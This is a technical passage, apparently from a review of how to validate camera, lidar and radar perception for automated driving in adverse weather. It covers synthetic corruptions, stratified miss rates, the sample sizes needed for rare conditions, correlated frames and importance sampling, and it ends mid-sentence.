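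*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker property: whether models that do well on synthetic conditions also do well on real ones. The models assign a class to every pixel and were all trained on the Cityscapes driving dataset. The study correlated their scores on artificially altered Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real images in adverse conditions.

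| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 effects | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic effects are a reliable proxy on average, though not for every condition. Developers filling an empty cell need the result for that cell's condition. Synthetic scores account for 75% of the variation in real scores for snow but only 12% for fog (the squared correlations). Synthetic frost scores predicted real fog scores better than synthetic fog scores did. The fog effect in this test ignores distance, so a method like Mohamed and Huang's might do better. Even with a perfect correlation, synthetic fog would only rank the models correctly, and all of them could still score far lower in real fog.

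A model can also give the same output on real and synthetic images for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared matched pairs of images using ten image generators and three fixed models, which predicted steering, drivable areas and lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels indicate what the output depended on. Whether the model used the same parts of the scene in both images was at most weakly related to how closely its outputs agreed or how alike the images looked. For example, a steering model might follow lane markings in the real image and artefacts in the sky in the synthetic one.

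This is a reason to distrust agreement between outputs as the only check. But Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that their pixel search is noisy and present it as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. Direct comparison with real failures is still necessary. The documentation for *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated fog dataset, likewise recommends validating results on real measurements before applying them to real fog.

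### Generated rain and haze in the stop-sign example

Hawkins fills the gaps in the stop-sign data with generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, then checks a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. This check can catch a sign with garbled lettering, but it can't show that the images help the detector miss fewer signs in real rain or glare. Showing that would require training the detector with and without the generated images and comparing the results on real ones, which the example doesn't do.

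Using altered images in the final test data is a more serious weakness. Where real images of difficult conditions are unavailable, the testers alter existing ones, and they use a haze filter to represent fog. The chosen model meets the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins presents this test as part of the evidence that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

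If a haze setting of 0.5 means that haze supplies half the light in each pixel, it corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away. For the same sign, a visibility of 100 metres would correspond to a setting of 0.91, far beyond the range in which the model met its requirement. The result also needs to be compared with human drivers' performance in the same conditions and with the model's failures in real fog.

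If real images of a condition are scarce, developers should reserve them for testing before using any for training. A fleet passes many of the same signs in wet and dry weather, so developers can pair the images by position, add synthetic rain to the dry ones, and count how often the model fails on both images in a pair. If the model fails on many real wet images but not on their synthetic counterparts, developers can still train on generated rain but can't use it as evidence of safety. If the remaining evidence shows that the detector meets its requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report this to the team responsible for the wider system, who can then add another sensor or restrict the ODD.

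## Testing a perception model condition by condition

As the stop-sign detector showed in heavy rain, an acceptable overall miss rate can hide a failure in one condition. The table shows an invented detector for the motorway function, tested on 1,000 independent encounters with other vehicles in each of three strata:

| Stratum | Exposure | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
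| Light rain | 9% | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| Light rain with low sun | 1% | 15% | 13% to 17% |

Weighted by exposure, the miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 15%, or 0.78%. This meets a 1% requirement, and would still do so if the detector missed 36% of vehicles in rain with low sun instead of 15%.

### Fixing the test before seeing the results

Developers should first choose the strata, then fix the metric and the operating threshold. They should report the result for each stratum with an uncertainty interval before combining the results, weighted by exposure.

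A team chooses its strata before testing because the results can influence the choice. A team that had seen the table could merge the two rain strata, which together have a miss rate of 3.3%, and meet a 5% limit for rain. Searching for bad strata after the test can instead turn up false failures. The stop-sign features have 183 pairs of values, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about nine pairs even if the model exactly met its limit in all of them. A stratum found by searching is worth investigating, but the team needs new data to confirm the failure.

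The test has to use the vehicle's operating threshold, the confidence below which the system discards a box. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a small university project, measured the threshold's effect on an existing detector, YOLOv8x. They looked for thresholds that would keep the average share of missed objects per image within 20%. On about 900 real images of fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. Separate thresholds met the limit in every condition but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

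Performance was much worse at night. On BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the miss rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image, which would make the output useless to most vehicles. A test report therefore needs both the miss rate and the false detection rate for each stratum. Using separate thresholds also requires the vehicle to recognise the weather, and Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators couldn't isolate fog.

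They propose setting the threshold from λ, the number of false detections a developer would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false detections on average and discarding it costs λp. The system should therefore keep the box when:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the rule keeps any box with a predicted probability of being real of at least 9.1%. This works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate in each condition. In fog, 17% of the boxes with predictions near 9.1% were real, so the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping.

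The developers also have to decide what counts as a miss. Taylor and colleagues let a box labelled "car" match a truck, because the vehicle should brake for either. If each class is scored separately, the same box counts as an error.

Each interval has to be based on the number of independent encounters in the stratum, not the number of frames. The overall rate needs an interval too. The variance of the overall rate is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by the square of that stratum's exposure. In the example, the overall interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so the test hasn't yet shown that the detector meets the 1% requirement. Nearly all that uncertainty comes from the dry stratum, because it has 90% of the weight.

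### Five detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and then, without further training, on ACDC, a Swiss dataset of adverse conditions. They used 490 ACDC images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night.

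Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to one another. All five trained for 100 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rate.

The score is mAP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The drop is the percentage of the clear-weather score lost in each condition, with any improvement recorded as zero. The robustness index is the unweighted mean of the four ACDC scores divided by the clear-weather score.

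| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog drop | Rain drop | Snow drop | Night drop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.6022 | 0.00% | 29.38% | 23.53% | 57.51% | 0.7261 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.6698 | 0.15% | 24.57% | 23.32% | 52.76% | 0.7479 |
| YOLO11m | 0.6818 | 0.00% | 24.11% | 24.36% | 53.58% | 0.7473 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5594 | 0.00% | 19.15% | 16.05% | 50.39% | 0.8041 |
| DETR | 0.2795 | 2.97% | 35.39% | 24.40% | 62.90% | 0.6859 |

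All five detectors did worst at night, and fog made almost no difference. DETR had the largest relative drop, 62.90% at night, and the lowest index. But it scored only 0.2795 in clear weather, so its absolute loss at night was about 0.18, the smallest of the five. YOLO11m lost 0.37.

The index also makes Faster R-CNN look better than it is, ranking it first even though YOLO11m scored higher in all four adverse conditions. The index measures how much of its clear-weather performance a detector keeps in adverse conditions, so a lower clear-weather score can raise it. It also gives fog and night equal weight, although most cars spend far more time in the dark than in fog.

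DETR's result is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the shared learning rate is about ten times the one DETR's designers used and the model may have trained badly. Gohari and colleagues found that Co-DETR, a much larger transformer, beat YOLOv8 in all 25 of their combinations of route and condition.

The drops differ even more between classes. These are the ranges across the five detectors:

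| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,000 |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 57 |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 22 |
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 829 |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the most sensitive class. That holds in rain and snow, but at night trucks lost more than buses with three of the five detectors. Both night figures are very uncertain, since there were only 22 trucks, and YOLO11m found five of them.

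Because the score gives each class equal weight, just 79 buses and trucks account for half of the night result. If the clear-weather and night scores both weight classes by the number of objects in the night images instead, YOLO11m's drop at night shrinks from 54% to 26%. Neither weighting is wrong, but readers also need to see the results for each class.

The study also reports precision and recall, which show why the threshold matters. At night, Faster R-CNN found 68.5% of cars and YOLO11m found 60.2%. But only 18% of Faster R-CNN's car boxes were correct, compared with 69% for YOLO11m. That is about 13 false car boxes per image for Faster R-CNN and one for YOLO11m. Faster R-CNN's higher recall may come entirely from a lower threshold.

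### What the calibration figures leave out

A detector is well calibrated if its boxes with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Mahin and colleagues group boxes by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of boxes in group × |share correct − average confidence|)

The YOLO detectors had errors of 0.0125 to 0.0214 in every condition. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.2017 in clear weather to 0.2843 in rain, and DETR's from 0.4383 to 0.5790 at night.

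The low calibration errors for YOLO are less reassuring than they look. YOLOv8n's error was slightly lower at night than on clear days (0.0140 against 0.0163), although its mAP fell by more than half. The measure ignores objects that get no box. Boxes with very low confidence, which the vehicle would discard, can also dominate it. If 98% of boxes have a confidence of 1% and are correct 1% of the time, and the other 2% have a confidence of 90% and are correct half the time, the calibration error is only 0.008. Yet confidence is far too high on the boxes the vehicle would act on. Measuring calibration only on boxes above the operating threshold avoids this second problem.

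### Separating the weather from the dataset

Faster R-CNN's score for trucks rose from 0.4787 on clear days to 0.6088 in fog. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to see, so the rise suggests that something other than weather changed. The drop formula counts this improvement as zero.

Moving from BDD100K to ACDC changes the camera, the country, the labelling rules and the traffic as well as the weather. The clear BDD100K images contain about 11 cars each and the ACDC images between four and five, so cars probably hide one another less often in ACDC. This could make the scenes easier and cancel out much of the harm done by fog. The reported drops therefore combine the effect of the weather with that of the other differences between the datasets, and one may partly offset the other.

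The detector study lists 1,661 images in its rain subset, but *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) describes 1,000 rainy images, of which 500 have public labels. If the extra images include some taken in normal weather, the detector's true performance drop in rain is larger than reported.

ACDC itself offers a way to separate the effects. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again by day in clear weather, and used GPS to match every adverse image to a normal one from nearly the same spot. Testing on the matched images would split the drop in two:

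total drop = (BDD100K clear − ACDC normal) + (ACDC normal − ACDC adverse)

The first bracket is the effect of changing datasets, and the second is mostly the effect of the condition. Someone would first have to label the vehicles in the normal images. The match is also imperfect because the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The night comparison would therefore be the least affected by other differences.

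Another option is to compare conditions within one dataset. About 40% of BDD100K's detection images show night, so the five detectors could have been tested on night images without a change of country or labelling rules. Taylor and colleagues' night result, with 28% to 36% of objects missed, comes from such a comparison.

Even a clean measurement would only describe how detectors generalise to conditions they never trained on. That helps in judging what happens when the ODD excludes fog but fog sets in during a journey. A developer whose ODD includes rain and night would train on both, as Gupta (2024) did in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, using BDD100K images from all weathers.

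Training on adverse images can make a large difference. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the same model, which assigns a class to every pixel, on different sets of images. The scores are IoU in per cent, averaged over 19 classes:

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear days) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog only | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
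| ACDC, night only | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC, all four conditions | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

The night score rose from 25.0 to 60.9 with only 1,600 training images. Only part of this gain comes from learning about darkness. The model trained only on foggy daytime images also beat the Cityscapes model at night, by almost 16 points, probably because it had learned from the same camera and Swiss roads. Adding adverse images didn't harm performance on clear days. Another model, HRNet, scored 81.2 on Cityscapes after training on both datasets and 80.4 after training on Cityscapes alone.

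### Lidar, radar and combined sensors

Conditions affect sensors differently. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) summarises the usual view that cameras degrade in poor visibility, that rain and fog scatter and weaken lidar's laser light, and that radar is inherently resilient. This view describes the sensors' signals, and a model that learns from a resilient signal can still fail.

*Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) compared two radar models on K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings in seven weather conditions. One model was trained only in normal weather and the other in all seven conditions. Training only in normal weather lowered the score for cars in light snow by more than 60%, and the model trained this way failed to detect buses and trucks in heavy snow and sleet. Overcast skies made little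 difference. Radar returns were much weaker in snow, so the inputs differed from that model's training data. Because both models were trained on the same amount of data from the same dataset, the result is stronger evidence about weather than a comparison across datasets.

Adding a sensor doesn't always improve detection. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing systems that combine lidar with radar. Detection improved in normal weather, but in adverse weather the gains were small or negative because snow and rain on the lens introduced misleading features. They then trained a model to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and suppress the rest, which raised average precision by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone.

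K-Radar's weather labels didn't show which images had this problem. Park and colleagues re-sorted its 58 sequences by the state of the camera image: 21 were clean, 28 partly obscured and 9 completely obscured. A system with several sensors therefore needs strata for each sensor's state as well as for the weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same types of weather in the training and test data, so they reveal little about performance in weather that is new to the model.

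### When attributes interact or vary together

The effect of darkness depends on the road. Gohari and colleagues report these scores (mAP in per cent) on four kinds of route, in low light and in no light:

| Route | YOLOv8, low / no light | Co-DETR, low / no light | SAM3, low / no light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 32.6 / 37.2 | 54.1 / 38.6 | 46.1 / 51.7 |
| Residential | 50.0 / 23.7 | 55.0 / 30.4 | 68.5 / 47.9 |
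| Rural | 39.8 / 28.2 | 47.3 / 29.0 | 63.7 / 53.7 |
| Highway | 36.1 / 12.9 | 62.1 / 25.6 | 60.5 / 26.8 |

On the highway all three models lost more than half their score, which the researchers attribute to motion blur at high speed combined with low contrast. On campus two of them did better with no light, although with 30 images per scenario that could be chance. YOLOv8's average of 25.5% with no light would therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on the highway, and the motorway function would need its own night test if its ODD included darkness.

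Confounding is a different problem. It arises when two attributes vary together in the data, so that the effect of one looks like the effect of the other. Roads are emptier at night, for example, so fewer vehicles hide behind others. In this invented example, darkness makes every vehicle harder to detect:

| | Miss rate, fully visible | Miss rate, partly hidden | Share partly hidden | Overall miss rate |
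|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Night | 3% | 15% | 10% | 4.2% |

Night looks safer overall because it has fewer hidden vehicles. If night traffic were as dense as day traffic, the night miss rate would be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 15%, or 9%. Something similar may explain why the traffic-sign detector mentioned earlier missed fewer signs at night than by day.

Both night figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 4.2% estimates how often the vehicle will miss others on real roads at night, so it is the figure to use in the exposure-weighted total. The 9% shows how darkness affects the detector and indicates what to expect on a busy evening. The same difficulty arises with weather. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes natural weather changes as entangled with scene content, how the scene was recorded and the severity of the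 weather.

Developers can reduce confounding by matching, which means comparing samples that differ only in the attribute of interest. ACDC's pairs show the same place, but the traffic differs. Simulation can hold everything else constant, although the weather is artificial. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of camera-based drone detection, rendered identical scenes in clear and adverse weather and found that adverse weather increased missed drones much more than false detections.

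When exact matches are scarce, regression can adjust for several attributes at once. A logistic regression models the chance p of missing an object:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × night + c × hidden + d × distance + e × (night × hidden)

Here "night" and "hidden" are each 1 or 0. The last term lets the effect of darkness depend on whether the vehicle is hidden. It is necessary in this example because darkness triples the odds of missing a fully visible vehicle but raises the odds of missing a hidden one by only about 60%.

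Regression can mislead in two ways. It will produce an estimate for dense traffic at 3 am even if the data contain none, by extrapolating from other conditions. It can also remove part of the effect it should measure. For instance, water on the windscreen is one of the ways rain harms a camera, so a regression that adjusts for it will understate the harm. Developers should adjust for things that merely accompany the condition being tested, such as traffic density, but not for its consequences.

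### Distance, occlusion and the vehicle's path

Objects are better units than frames for a safety test. If a frame contains 19 parked cars and a motorcycle directly ahead, a detector that misses only the motorcycle still has a recall of 95% on that frame. Averaging over frames also distorts the result, because a frame with one vehicle then counts as much as a frame with 20.

Distance matters because a detection has to come early enough to act on. If a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance from 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) is:

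30.6 × 0.5 + 30.6² / (2 × 6) = 93 metres

In light rain, where the motorway function is limited to 80 km/h, the vehicle needs about 60 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². Detecting a stationary lorry at 75 metres is therefore early enough in the rain, but too late in the dry, where the function can drive faster. A single recall figure for all distances can't show whether the model detects objects early enough in each condition.

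Published tests often leave out the distances that matter most. Park and colleagues evaluate a corridor that extends 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to each side. It is wide enough to cover the vehicle's path and roughly the lanes beside it, but it ends 21 metres short of the stopping distance at 110 km/h. Gohari and colleagues exclude objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. With the camera in the stop-sign example, that rule would exclude every sign at 80 metres.

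Because fog hides distant objects most, the result for a "fog" stratum also depends on how far away its objects are. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a model for each condition and found that performance on people, riders and bicycles was worst in fog. The IoU for people was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow. They suggest the cause is low contrast combined with the small size of distant people in the image. The study of five detectors found small drops for cars in fog, but the drops may be larger for cars far ahead.

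For the motorway function, a useful stratum might be vehicles in the car's own lane or the next one, less than half hidden, at 90 to 150 metres. An encounter would count as missed if the detector hadn't reliably found the vehicle by the time the car reached its stopping distance. Developers also have to define relevance in advance, or they could dismiss misses as irrelevant. The definition should allow for movement, because a person standing on the hard shoulder may step into the lane. But each further division leaves fewer samples in each stratum. Splitting the 22 trucks in the ACDC night images by distance, occlusion and lane would leave most strata with one truck or none.

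## How many test samples a rare condition needs

Suppose a detector found all 22 trucks in ACDC's night images. Its measured miss rate would be zero, but a detector that misses one truck in 20 would also find all 22 about a third of the time. A perfect score therefore gives only an upper bound on the miss rate, and the bound depends on the number of trucks.

Let p be the highest miss rate that the safety requirement permits. If encounters are independent, a detector exactly at this limit gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Developers choose a small risk, α, of passing a detector that is no better than the limit. They then need enough encounters to satisfy:

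(1 − p)^n ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives this bound for fatal accidents per kilometre, but it applies equally to missed vehicles per encounter. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), showing that the miss rate is below 0.001 takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. For small p, the number of encounters needed at this confidence level is close to 3/p.

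Solving for p instead gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 − α^(1/n) after n encounters without a miss. For 22 trucks the bound is 12.7%, so a detector that found all of them could still miss one truck in eight. For the 23 buses that Mahin and colleagues count in ACDC's fog images, it would be 12.2%. For the 2,000 cars at night it would be 0.15% if they were independent, but they come from only 487 images.

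### Allowing for misses

A test can also permit some misses, as long as it includes more encounters. These are the numbers needed at 95% confidence:

| Misses permitted | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Developers have to choose the row of the table before the test. If they plan for no misses in 2,995 encounters, but respond to a single miss by extending the test to 4,742 and accepting the detector if it misses no more, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

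The zero-miss test needs the fewest encounters, but it fails many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, calculate that a test needs 19,439 encounters, with up to 12 misses allowed, to give such a detector an 80% chance of passing.

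### Frames that show the same vehicle

A car filming one lorry for a second at 30 frames a second collects 30 images but only one encounter. If the detector misses the lorry in the first frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter, and m the number of frames. The variance of the number of misses has m terms of p(1 − p), one for each frame, and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of frames. The sum is m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

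effective sample size = frames / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the same formula for repeated attempts by an AI model. With 3,000 frames, 30 from each encounter, and a correlation of 0.9 within encounters, the design effect is 27.1, so the frames are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. If the detector misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.7%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give. A faster camera would hardly help, because the frames from one encounter are equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or 1.11, independent frames.

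Developers can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, since every result is the same. Counting each encounter as one sample is safer, and here it gives 100 samples and a bound of 3.0%. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, calls pooling correlated frames "pseudo-replication" and treats each video as one unit.

Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose 3,000 encounters in heavy rain come from 20 storms, with 150 in each, and the correlation within a storm is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05, or 8.45, which reduces the effective sample to 355. The reduction is large despite the low correlation because each storm contributes so many encounters. Recording more encounters in the same 20 storms could never raise the effective sample above 400.

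When a test contains misses, developers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole groups. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) does this for 27,000 trials from 704 videos. It repeatedly draws videos at random, keeps all the trials from each chosen video together, and recalculates the score. The spread of the scores gives an interval that accounts for the correlation. But the paper doesn't use this method for single cells, because each cell has trials from too few videos. Rare strata have the same problem. The method also fails without misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero and the interval has no width.

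### Testing many strata at once

The stop-sign feature table has 1,728 cells, so testing each with 2,995 encounters would take 5.2 million encounters. A cell whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing its test, so if there were 100 such cells, about five would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of passing any bad cell at or below 5%. With 1,728 tests, α becomes 0.000029. Each cell then needs about 10,400 encounters without a miss, or 18 million across all cells.

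Developers should correct for the number of tests if they keep the cells that pass and remove the others from the ODD, because each additional bad cell makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. They don't need the correction if they release the system only when all cells pass, because any bad cell would still have to pass its own test.

But with so many tests, even a very good detector will probably fail at least one. A detector that misses one sign in a million is 1,000 times better than required, yet it has only a 0.6% chance of completing all 5.2 million encounters without a miss. Developers would have to allow some misses in each cell, which further increases the number of encounters needed.

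### The driving needed to find the samples

Suppose a stratum makes up 0.1% of driving, and the car meets one relevant vehicle every 10 km within it. Collecting the basic 2,995 encounters would take about 30,000 km inside the stratum, which requires about 30 million km of undirected driving. The corrected figure of 10,400 encounters would require more than 100 million km. If crews spent 10% of their driving in the stratum, the basic test would need only about 300,000 km in total.

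Developers can also apply the bound directly to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses an ISO 21448 example for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is braking for no reason, and the benchmark is the average distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions. The example assumes that unintended braking events follow a Poisson distribution, with independent events at a constant rate per kilometre. The distance to drive without an event is then −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate. A constant rate is doubtful if low sun or spray triggers the braking, because the result then depends on how much of each the test drivers encountered.

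Testing perception directly against the rate of fatal accidents is infeasible. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that an average human driver in Germany causes at most one fatal accident per 250 million km. They require automated cars to be at least 10 times safer and allow perception to account for at most half of the permitted risk. Even under their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames, costing about €1.2 trillion, or a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They optimistically treat frames taken 10 metres apart as independent, although a car approaching a stationary lorry from 150 metres away would take 15 such frames of the same lorry.

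### Merging strata and sharing data between them

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed published ways of reducing field tests and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. Most work by adding an assumption, and many no longer bound the miss rate in a single stratum:

| Remedy | Main assumption | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging strata | The merged strata have similar miss rates | The merged stratum, and its members only loosely |
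| Hierarchical Bayesian model | The strata resemble one another as the model supposes | Each stratum, if the assumption holds |
| Allocating tests by risk | Exposure and severity are known | The total, and any stratum that still gets enough samples |
| Importance sampling | The probability of every test case is known | The total for the conditions in the model |
| Splitting the vehicle target | The parts cover every route to a collision | The total |
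| Redundant channels | Their errors are almost uncorrelated | The total |

Merging cells reduces the number of encounters needed only if developers have other grounds for believing that the cells are alike. Suppose they merge ten cells with equal exposure and see no misses in 2,995 encounters drawn at random from all ten. The merged miss rate is below 0.1%, but one cell could still have a miss rate of up to 1% if the other nine had none. To show that every cell is below 0.1%, developers would have to show that the merged rate is below 0.01%, which takes 29,956 encounters without a miss, about as many as ten separate tests.

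*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the same difficulty in fairness testing, where evaluators often merge small groups into categories such as "other". It proposes using regression to estimate performance for each group instead, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. That reliability depends on the regression describing the groups correctly. For example, a regression without the right interaction term could underestimate the miss rate for obscured signs in fog after dark.

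A hierarchical Bayesian model shares data between strata without merging them. It treats their miss rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates from the data how much they vary. In a simple version, the estimate for one stratum is:

estimated miss rate = (misses + k × average miss rate) / (encounters + k)

The weight k is large if the strata are similar. Suppose the average is 2% and k is 200. A stratum with 3 misses in 20 encounters has a measured miss rate of 15%, but the model estimates 3.2%. This estimate is an improvement if the three misses were bad luck, but it understates the miss rate if light rain with low sun really is much worse than other conditions. With 150 misses in 1,000 encounters, the estimate would be 12.8%, so the data eventually outweigh the average, but a rare stratum may never have that much data.

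The saving comes from sharing data, not from Bayesian statistics itself. A flat prior, which treats all miss rates as equally likely before the test, reduces the number of miss-free encounters needed to show a rate below 0.1% only from 2,995 to 2,994.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a Bayesian method that keeps the strata apart. Each combination of conditions has its own estimate of reliability and its own uncertainty:

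uncertainty = W / (observations + W)

W is typically 2 for a yes-or-no outcome, so a stratum with 22 observations has an uncertainty of 8%, and an empty one has 100%. The method then weights the strata by how often they occur to produce one overall guarantee, which developers get alongside the separate estimates for each stratum. Herd and colleagues report that, for a detector trained on BDD100K, the separate estimates revealed conditions where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

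When the weather estimate is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible conditions. If the system estimates a 30% chance of rain, a miss counts as 0.3 of a miss in rain and 0.7 of a miss in dry weather. This is reasonable when the probabilities are accurate, but a poor weather estimator would attribute many failures in rain to dry weather.

### Allocating a fixed number of tests

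*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes directing the test budget towards named parts of the data where safety-relevant misses are most likely. The best allocation depends on whether developers want to measure misses across all the data or in only one part.

The invented motorway detector had 1,000 encounters in each of three strata. To estimate the overall miss rate as precisely as possible, developers should make the number of encounters in each stratum proportional to:

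exposure × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate))

For the same 3,000 encounters, this gives about 2,390 in the dry, 475 in light rain and 135 in light rain with low sun. The margin of error on the overall rate falls from 0.40 to 0.29 percentage points, but the margin in light rain with low sun, where the detector is weakest, grows from about 2 points to 6. If a miss there were ten times as harmful and developers wanted to estimate total harm rather than the overall rate, they would also multiply by severity, which would give that stratum about 960 encounters.

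Developers can also relax the limit in rare strata. A stratum with 0.1% of driving and a permitted miss rate of 1% adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and testing it takes 299 encounters instead of the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit. However, the permitted miss rate is then ten times higher for anyone who drives in that condition. Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average risk to society macroscopic, and a safety argument has to address both.

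### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately draws difficult cases and then corrects for having done so. If q(x) is the probability of choosing case x for the test and p(x) is its probability on the road, the estimate from N cases is:

miss rate = (1/N) × sum over missed cases of p(x) / q(x)

If a kind of case is 100 times as common in the test as on the road, each miss counts as one hundredth of a miss. Reweighting the heavy-rain results is a simple version of this, with one weight per stratum. More ambitious methods search within a stratum for the cases where the system is most likely to fail.

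In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a traffic sign classifier fails on noisy images. They added random noise to images it had labelled correctly, at a level that made it fail about twice in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.2 million noisy images to estimate that rate to within 10%. Their method trained a second network to predict which noise would cause a failure, then sampled mostly around those predictions. It needed 418,983 images, a 43-fold reduction. A more cautious version needed only 118,370 but overstated the failure rate 14-fold.

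Arief and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the noise because they had chosen it, but nobody can write down the probability of every image of heavy rain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly notes that accelerated and Bayesian methods typically require fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

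In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained a small network to predict whether a real detector would find a vehicle, using 14 numbers for the vehicle's type, position, rotation and occlusion rather than an image. They then used this network in place of the detector in a simulated car that had to brake behind another. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crashes. After ten rounds of learning which missed detections made a crash more likely, 52 of 100 simulations ended in a crash, and reweighting these results gave a crash probability of about 5 in 10^15.

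That number is too small to believe as a real crash rate. The simulation draws each detection independently given the 14 numbers, which don't include weather or time of day. If the camera failed throughout one approach in a billion, the true probability would be 200,000 times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge the missing conditions, and they had no true crash rate to compare with their result. The method gives better evidence of which sequences of misses cause crashes than of how often they happen.

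### Splitting the vehicle's target

Vaicenavicius and colleagues, most of them at the Lithuanian company Sensmetry, divide the target for a whole vehicle between its surroundings and its perception system. In their simplified example, a car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road and has to brake for stationary objects. The number of collisions is then:

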